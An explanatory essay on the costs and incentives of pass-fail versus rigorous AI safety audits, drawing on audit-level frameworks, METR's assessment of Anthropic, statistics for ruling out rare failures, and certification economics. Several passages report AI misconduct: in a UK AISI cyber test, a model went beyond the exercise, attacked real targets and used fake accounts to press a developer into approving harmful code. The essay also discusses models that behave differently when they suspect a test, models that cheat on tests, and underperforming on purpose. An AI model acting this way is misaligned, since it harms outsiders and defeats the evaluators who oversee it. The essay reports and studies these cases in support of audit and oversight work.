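# The economics of rigorous and pass-fail AI safety audits

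## What a pass-fail check and a rigorous audit each examine

In an AI safety audit, an outside party examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models and keep much of the information relevant to their safety internal, including how they trained the models, the results of their own tests, and who agreed to a release and why. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a young field in which most outside testers get the same access as an ordinary user. When a developer does grant more access, it can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what is published.

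Four parties have a stake in an audit. The developer builds the system, and the auditor examines it. A relying party, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot, an insurer pricing a policy, a regulator or an investor, acts on the result without having examined the system itself. The public includes people whom the system may harm even if they have never used it.

A pass-fail check is a short, standardised audit whose published result is only whether the system met a set standard. In a rigorous audit, the auditor sees non-public information, can follow up on anything that looks odd, and writes a report explaining its reasoning and limitations.

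### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model produces working code for a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor may do both, but also weighs the evidence and assures others that a statement is accurate or that a company meets a standard. A certificate is a published pass, and someone who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether it rests on a week of form-filling or a year of investigation.

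Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, ran a typical short evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days through an API, which lets outside software send text to a model and get text back. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. The evaluation measured one ability in one model, so it is not a finding about how safely Anthropic operates.

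### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an auditor can find out depends on how much of the system the developer lets them see. For example, this access affects how well they can judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

With black-box access, the auditor types in questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings. For example, the developer might let the auditor read some of the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, to look for signs of information that the answer leaves out, without handing over the model itself. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect everything, including the weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training. The auditor can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then test what it can do.

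The boundaries are loose. Even the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe gives auditors more than a customer gets, because it adds to black-box access a view of the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch its safety filters on or off. They also want auditors to have information that access to a model can't provide, such as incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and conversations with staff.

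### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the audit's access, time and methods. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels, which have not been adopted as a standard. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, but the scale is still the most detailed one available.

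| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; organisation chart; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave); interviews with key staff | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
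| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking for models that underperform on purpose; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to look into any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company takes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
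| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Physical checks on hardware; several audit teams working independently; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Each level costs more than the one below it, and the extra money mostly reduces how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's written statements. An AAL-2 auditor works mainly from direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is trying to deceive them. An AAL-3 auditor can look anywhere, but Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious party still would not rely on the result when the stakes are highest. AAL-4 is meant for such a party and is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage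 and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The AAL scale has no level for pass-fail checks because it sorts audits by what the auditor did, while "pass-fail" describes how the result is published. Most such checks would be at AAL-1 or below. If the checker only compares a company's policies with a list, or runs a public test on the commercially available product, the work falls below AAL-1. A standard set of tests on several versions of a system, plus some internal documents and a few interviews, would reach AAL-1, though Brundage and colleagues concede that work at that level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. It is hard for a check designed to be short and standardised to go higher, since AAL-2 takes months and much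 of its value comes from the auditor choosing what to investigate. A company could still publish the result of a deep audit as a simple pass. Brundage and colleagues envisage certifications at AAL-3 that would lapse automatically when something material changed.

A rigorous audit in the sense used above begins at about AAL-2. An AAL-1 engagement with a candid report is a borderline case.

### How a correct check can mislead

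A check can produce a false pass by approving a system that does not meet the standard. A narrow check can also be right about what the auditor examined but mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

One form they name is portfolio blindness. A developer usually runs more than one system. Besides the public chatbot, there may be research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product on sale. An auditor may correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled, but an insurer that treats the pass as a verdict on the developer has learned nothing about the internal tools, which may be more dangerous. This can happen without anyone meaning to hide anything, because the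 best-behaved system is also likely to be the easiest to audit.

Configuration drift occurs when an AI system changes after its audit. The system's behaviour depends on the model, but also on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate, and the rules that route requests to one model or another. An auditor might pass an office assistant in March, and in April the developer might let it send email and loosen a filter. The model is the same and the certificate is still on the website, but the auditor never tested the version customers now use. The mismatch can also exist from the first day if the auditor worked on a test set-up that differed from the live one. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to confirm that the model they examined is the one in service.

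Deep audits are open to both mistakes, but the auditor can state in a reasoned report which systems they examined, in which configuration and on what date. These details, which a bare pass omits, help a careful reader allow for the mistakes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI developer so far. METR studied the company more than any one model, to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build its successor could leave less time to understand and control the models that follow.

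The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, computing power by type of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The study resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and in access to people and records, though it pursued a narrower question than a full audit at that level would.

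Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks", those with a clearly gradable result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

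Unreleased models mattered a good deal to the finding. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models' scores rule this out.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace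 of progress, with AI as the plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) A yes-or-no answer about the threshold would not have shown how close the estimates were to it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

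Outside readers can dispute the index, but they have to take the 80 percent figure on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny says the material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the reasons for crediting AI with the continuing speed-up are also missing.

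Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. This is a fair case for some redaction, but deep access need not mean redaction on this scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions marked in the text, held back nothing important to the conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject, since knowing how a rival speeds up its research is especially valuable to a competitor.

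### Harm to outsiders and quality that buyers cannot judge

Some of the damage from an unsafe AI system falls on people who have no dealings with its developer. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients suffer even if the hospital was never a customer. Economists call this a negative externality. Because of it, an audit's private benefit, meaning its value to the company paying for it, can be much smaller than its value to society, and a company that weighs the price only against its private benefit may turn down an audit that was well worth doing. Rival developers can also be harmed. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and warn that one prominent failure can set back a whole industry, including its safer firms.

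The other difficulty is that audits are much like what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A driver whose mechanic replaced the brakes, for example, may never learn whether they needed replacing. If no disaster follows an audit, the auditor may have been thorough, the system may have been safe all along, or a flaw may not have surfaced yet. Relying parties are in the worst position, since the developer watched the auditor work and knows which questions came up.

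Brundage and colleagues see a related problem in the market for AI systems, where careful developers pay for safety work and careless ones can make similar claims for less. They hope audits will show customers which developers are careful, but this works only if customers can tell a careful audit from a careless one. Most of the key evidence is missing from METR's November report, so a reader's confidence in the report rests largely on METR's reputation.

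## What each kind of audit costs and what it can detect

An auditor pays for test runs, expert staff and a secure way to examine the model. The developer also spends employee time on the audit and may lose sales if the audit delays a release. A pass-fail check is cheap mainly because it requires little beyond the test runs and some paperwork.

The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites this estimate among the arguments against compulsory audits, but also cites a comment that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both can be right, depending on the developer. Training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026),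 an article from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A $300,000 audit would add less than 1 percent to that, but a start-up that adapts someone else's model might spend less than $300,000 on its whole product.

### Test runs

Tests with fixed questions and short answers are the cheapest. HELM, a Stanford test suite from 2022, tested each language model on 42 scenarios, and the API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. Researchers later cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. This saving is less useful in a safety audit, because a small sample of questions can show which of two models is better on average but will usually miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand answers.

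Costs rise when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face collected these prices:

| Test | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent handling customer-service tasks for an airline | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | One agent answering questions as a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent entering 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
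| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Most of these are tests of ability, but a safety test that gives an agent a long task has the same kinds of cost. The ranges are wide because the cost depends on both the model and the software around it. In one set of tests, costs differed 33-fold between set-ups doing identical tasks.

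A single attempt at each task is also weak evidence of reliability. In one test, the agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Using only tasks of middling difficulty makes agent tests 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, a smaller saving than shortcuts provide for tests with fixed questions.

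### Staff, secure access and delay

Labour can easily cost more than computing. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took a little over half a person-year of work. At a guessed $400,000 per year for an expert's time, including overheads, that work would cost roughly $215,000, in line with the Chamber of Commerce's estimate. METR's total expenses in 2025 were $8.2 million, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the nonprofit. This figure understates the resources METR used because, although METR takes no funding from AI companies, it uses many free tokens, the units of text by which those companies charge for their models.

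Hugging Face told NTIA that the cost of an audit depends on technical and legal expertise, knowledge of the setting where people will use the system, data preparation, and computing power.

An accident in July 2026 showed why secure access matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it usually did then, and ran the test without Anthropic's normal safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a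 real developer into approving harmful code.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that several teams, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered the tests' design. AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, eight weeks after it reported the incident.

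Auditors also have to protect the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. Both make companies more willing to grant access, but an auditor who reads a summary doesn't see the evidence directly.

Developers seldom publish how much staff time an audit takes. Interviews probably account for less than half of it, since employees also have to find the records, explain them and check the draft report for secrets. If twenty employees each spent a week on an audit, their time would cost the developer about $150,000, at the same $400,000 a year per employee. Letting auditors run specific queries on the company's data instead of obtaining all of it, a suggestion that NTIA passes on, would reduce this burden.

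Delay can cost a developer more than everything else in an audit combined. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks with any AI model. Just after a model first reaches a score, that price falls by 66 percent a quarter, perhaps because a company can charge a premium only until its competitors catch up. At that rate, the price of a new model's abilities would fall by about 15 percent during a two-week audit and 56 percent during a ten-week one. A developer facing losses on that scale would care much more about the auditor's schedule than about the fee.

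However, a rigorous audit need not delay a release. Brundage and colleagues propose examining things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and doing separate reviews after major changes such as a new release.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

A system that passes all *n* runs of an auditor's test may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For large *n* this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

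| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $30 million |

METR's total expenses for 2025 would cover little more than a quarter of the cost in the last row. Ten dollars is a middling price for a run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about $2 per run, but PaperBench costs about $475 per paper, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost more than $14 million. These figures assume that the auditor sees no failures. If the auditor sees one, supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs.

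Common failures take far fewer runs to find. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in about a fifth of AISI's runs, and at that rate an auditor has a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once in 13 runs. A pass-fail check with 300 runs can give fair evidence against failures that happen more than 1 percent of the time. That may be enough for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. But if a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand failures daily, which would be intolerable if each one gave someone usable instructions for a weapon.

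### When the rule of three breaks down

An auditor who writes 300 prompts and tries 100 variations of each has 30,000 runs, but they are not independent, because a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 2,750 independent runs, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

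The rule also doesn't account for attackers, who search for failures rather than running into them by chance. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They can then repeat whatever worked and post it online.

Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI's 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave with its safeguards on. A test without internet access could not have led to an attack on real people, however many times AISI ran it.

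Faulty scoring also causes errors. In the original version of the airline test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. AISI uses an automated monitor to catch models cheating on its tests, and treats the number of cases caught as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. If a monitor catches only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

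Knowing where failures are likely to occur can reduce the number of test runs an audit needs. Suppose an auditor has strong reasons to think that all the dangerous failures come from 1 percent of requests, such as those about pathogens. To rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they only need to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 within that group. This takes 300 clean runs and costs $3,000, instead of 30,000 runs and $300,000. The saving depends on the auditor being right about where the failures are. Incident reports, training records and an examination of the model's internal workings can all help the auditor find them, so spending money on access and expertise can save a good deal on test runs.

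### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, the auditor uses each result to decide what to test next. Investigators work this way naturally, but ordinary statistical tests require them to fix a plan in advance. An auditor who keeps checking the numbers, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually find one even if the system is fine. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the auditor change course or stop at any point without raising the rate of false alarms.

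The method works like a series of bets. In a simple version with invented numbers, the standard requires a system to be right at least 90 percent of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the system will fail in a group that looks weak. Each failure multiplies the money by 4, and each correct answer cuts it by a third. If the system is right exactly 90 percent of the time, the bets are fair, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If it does better, the auditor loses money on average.

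If every bet is fair or losing, the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, no matter how they pick the cases or when they stop. Four failures in ten cases would bring the auditor about $22, which is enough to conclude, at the usual 5 percent error rate, that the system falls short somewhere.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI system that extracts details of patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. The standard was 83 percent, so an audit that checked only the average would have passed the system. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and detected the problem more often than every fixed plan except one, which used prior knowledge of where the system was weak. In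 a separate simulation with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could prove the failure with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

A pass takes longer to justify than a fail, because a few failures can show that a system falls short, while a string of successes may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong places. The method therefore also tests whether this auditor would find a failing group within a set budget of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can reliably pass a system on this test before the auditor has used the budget. In the simulations, auditors with weak fixed plans often passed flawed systems. Such a pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would, given enough cases, find any failing group that exists.

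Adaptive testing does not replace the 30,000 runs when rare failures matter. The experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5 percent of cases and in which the system did badly on average, not for disasters that occur once in 10,000 runs. The auditor in the experiments was also a computer program, so it is still unknown how well the method works with human investigators.

### Models that suspect a test

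A clean result means less if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic looked for this in its own safety tests with tools that read a model's internal workings. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to think it was being tested and to let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so readers do not know how far to discount the results.

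If suspicion always made the model behave well, 43 percent of clean runs would provide no evidence about ordinary use, and 30,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as about 17,000. The auditor could make up for that with more runs, unless the model is most suspicious in the scenarios that matter most. In that case, the auditor has to build more realistic tests, which takes skilled labour, or look inside the model, which takes at least grey-box access. A checker who sees only the model's answers will miss any suspicion that the model does not put into words.

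Bad results can be ambiguous too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models noticed the test.

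This part of an audit will probably get more expensive. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Evaluators often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, people will have to do more of the checking or find other evidence.

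### Falling test prices and scarce auditors

Falling computing prices might make audits much cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of a test run fell as fast, the $30 million test would cost about $2.3 million a year later and less than $200,000 the year after.

However, this decline applies to a fixed level of ability, and auditors of frontier AI need to test the newest models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that testing new abilities thoroughly and promptly could cost millions of dollars a year, even though the same abilities soon become much cheaper to run. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer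 reasoning models use enough extra tokens per task to outweigh the drop in token prices. An auditor testing an agent pays for whole tasks, so Zhu's measure is more relevant to a frontier audit. Roodman's is a better guide to the cost of checking an ordinary product built on an older or smaller model, so pass-fail checks of such products should get cheaper quickly.

Expert labour shows no sign of a similar fall in price. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the kind of auditing system proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many realise. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation and nuclear security. As a rough first approximation, it estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US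 or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. At the $400,000 a year assumed above, 200 employees would cost $80 million a year, about ten times METR's expenses in 2025.

Auditors could save some labour and computing by sharing their work. Hugging Face notes that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests, then publish only a final score that others can't build on. Publishing the full records in a common format would let the next auditor spend their budget on new tests. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so new tests will always be necessary.

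Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme with several tiers, so the number of auditors can grow quickly without lowering quality. If demand grows faster than the supply of qualified people, developers will pay higher fees and wait longer, and some auditors will be tempted to sell less thorough audits under the same name.

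## Which audit a developer buys when none is required

A developer that is free to choose will buy a rigorous audit only if the extra benefit to itself exceeds the extra cost. An example with invented figures shows how easily this condition can fail.

A new release is worth $100 million to its developer, before the cost of audits and accidents. A pass-fail check costs $20,000 and prevents no harm. A rigorous audit costs $2 million, including staff time, and finds faults that would have caused $10 million of expected harm (the damage from each possible accident multiplied by its probability). The developer would have borne 10 percent of this harm, for example through lawsuits and refunds, and other people would have borne the rest.

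| | Pass-fail check | Rigorous audit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the audit | $0.02 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm to the developer | $1 million | none |
| **Left for the developer** | **$98.98 million** | **$98 million** |
| Expected harm to everyone else | $9 million | none |
| **Left for society as a whole** | **$89.98 million** | **$98 million** |

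If customers cannot tell the two audits apart, both lead to the same sales. The rigorous audit saves the developer $1 million but costs an extra $1.98 million, so the developer buys the pass-fail check. This leaves the developer $980,000 better off and society $8.02 million worse off than if it had bought the rigorous audit.

More generally, the developer buys the rigorous audit if

*bH* + *R* > *C*

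where *H* is the extra harm the audit prevents, *b* is the share of that harm the developer would have borne, *R* is the extra profit from customers who recognise and value a rigorous audit, and *C* is its extra cost, including any delay to the release. In the example, *R* is zero. For society, the audit is worth buying whenever *H* is greater than *C*. So with these figures, any audit that costs between $1 million and $10 million more than the check is worth having, but the developer won't buy it.

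The check prevents nothing, so a developer has a reason to buy it only if the certificate brings in more than $20,000, or 0.02 percent of the value of the release. One customer that checks for an independent audit before buying might be enough.

### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and makes buyers offer even less.

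In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited both sides. Put into dollars, the cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. Other prices fail too, because the average car on offer is never worth more than three-quarters of the price to a buyer.

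In the same way, if customers can't judge an AI system's safety or the quality of its audit, auditors who charge $2 million lose business to those who charge $20,000.

Akerlof points out that when buyers judge each product by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the sellers as a group. This applies to audits too, even though a developer chooses how good an audit to buy, while a car's quality is already settled when it goes on sale. Suppose 20 developers have certificates, and customers would pay any of them $5 million more if they knew its audit was rigorous. If one developer upgrades to a rigorous audit, and customers eventually notice only that certified systems have become slightly safer on average, each of the 20 gains $250,000. The developer that paid for the audit therefore gets a twentieth of the reward, and its rivals get the rest.

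Akerlof lists several institutions that help buyers in such markets, including guarantees, licences and brand names. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers have kept up their sales by offering customers a guarantee in the form of an unlimited indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses. This gives the provider a reason to find faults that would hurt its customers, but other people harmed by the system have no such contract.

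Licences that are hard to get could show customers which auditors are competent. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) predicted that organisations offering credentials to AI auditors would compete by making training faster, cheaper and worse. They give no data on whether this has happened, but the incentive they describe also favours the $20,000 check. They want governments to set a minimum standard of competence.

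### Why a certifier might reveal very little

An auditor who knows a lot about a product may still earn the most by publishing little. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies firms that inspect products and decide what to tell buyers. It finds that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes Lizzeri's main result more starkly, as a monopolist charging for a test that tells the market nothing.

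Developers may pay for a test that every system passes, even though customers learn nothing from it. Suppose AI systems are worth between $0 and $10 million to customers, spread evenly, and each developer knows the value of its own. If every developer buys a certificate, customers pay the average value, $5 million. But customers might assume that a developer without a certificate was hiding a worthless system. Each developer would then be willing to pay almost $5 million for a certificate.

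Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a second certifier could offer the best developers a test that proves how good their systems are. Once they left the first certifier, the average value of the remaining systems would fall, and the next-best developers would want to leave too. Fazeli (2019), in *Competition in Certification Markets*, finds a less complete separation, in which one certifier sets a high standard and its competitor a low one. Customers can learn something about a seller from its choice of certifier. In AI, this would mean rigorous audits and cheap checks both survived, at different prices, as long as customers knew which was which.

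DeMarzo and colleagues are less optimistic about what happens when sellers choose the test. In their main model, the seller doesn't know its product's quality at first, picks a test in private and publishes the result only if it wants to. Some tests produce no usable result, so a developer that fails can claim its test was inconclusive. Customers are suspicious of a developer with nothing to show, but they cannot be sure that it failed.

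When no audit is required, a seller buys one to distinguish itself from sellers who publish nothing. Showing more than a pass gains it nothing on average, because higher prices for excellent products are offset by lower prices for those that barely passed. So sellers will choose a pass-fail test over a detailed one if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a usable result.

Sellers will also choose a test that is too easy. Suppose systems' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 million, and the test works 80 percent of the time. The model implies that sellers prefer a test that passes any system worth more than about $31 million, though a threshold of about $57 million would bring prices closest to the systems' true values. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard for certificates.

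This happens even though customers in the model know exactly which test lies behind a published pass. Teaching customers to tell audits apart might therefore not be enough to create demand for rigorous ones. But the model leaves out an important benefit of audits, because sellers in it cannot repair the faults that a test reveals. The result also changes when sellers start with some private information about quality. Those with good news then choose harder tests to set themselves apart, so a developer with strong internal evidence of safety has more reason to want a strict audit than one without such evidence.

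### Shopping for a pass

A developer that dislikes one auditor's conclusion may be able to try another. Companies that issue bonds have long done this with credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to default and are usually paid by the issuer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer that sees each agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication. Some investors in the model understand the agencies' incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

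A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a flattering rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the market works better with one agency than with two under a broad range of conditions.

Shopping for an auditor can mislead people even when every auditor is honest. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries five auditors has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one false pass. It can publish that one and withhold the others. With a 2 percent error rate, the chance would be about 10 percent. Bolton and colleagues credit Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), among others, with showing that noisier ratings give issuers more room to shop. This is a concern for AI, where a short audit can easily miss a rare failure.

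An agency may also inflate a rating on purpose if the fee is worth more than the likely damage to its reputation. In the model, this is more tempting with large or repeat clients and during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agency. Studies of actual ratings broadly fit these predictions. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so losing one as a client would hurt an auditor badly.

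Lizzeri reaches the opposite conclusion about competition from Bolton and colleagues, largely because they make different assumptions about certifiers. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule, whereas Bolton and colleagues assume that rating agencies make no such commitment and are kept honest only by the fear of losing their reputation. AI auditing currently looks more like credit rating in this respect. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually hire evaluators under confidential, one-off contracts, and that the safety documents published with new models sometimes do not name the evaluators. A customer reading such a document cannot know how many other evaluators the developer approached.

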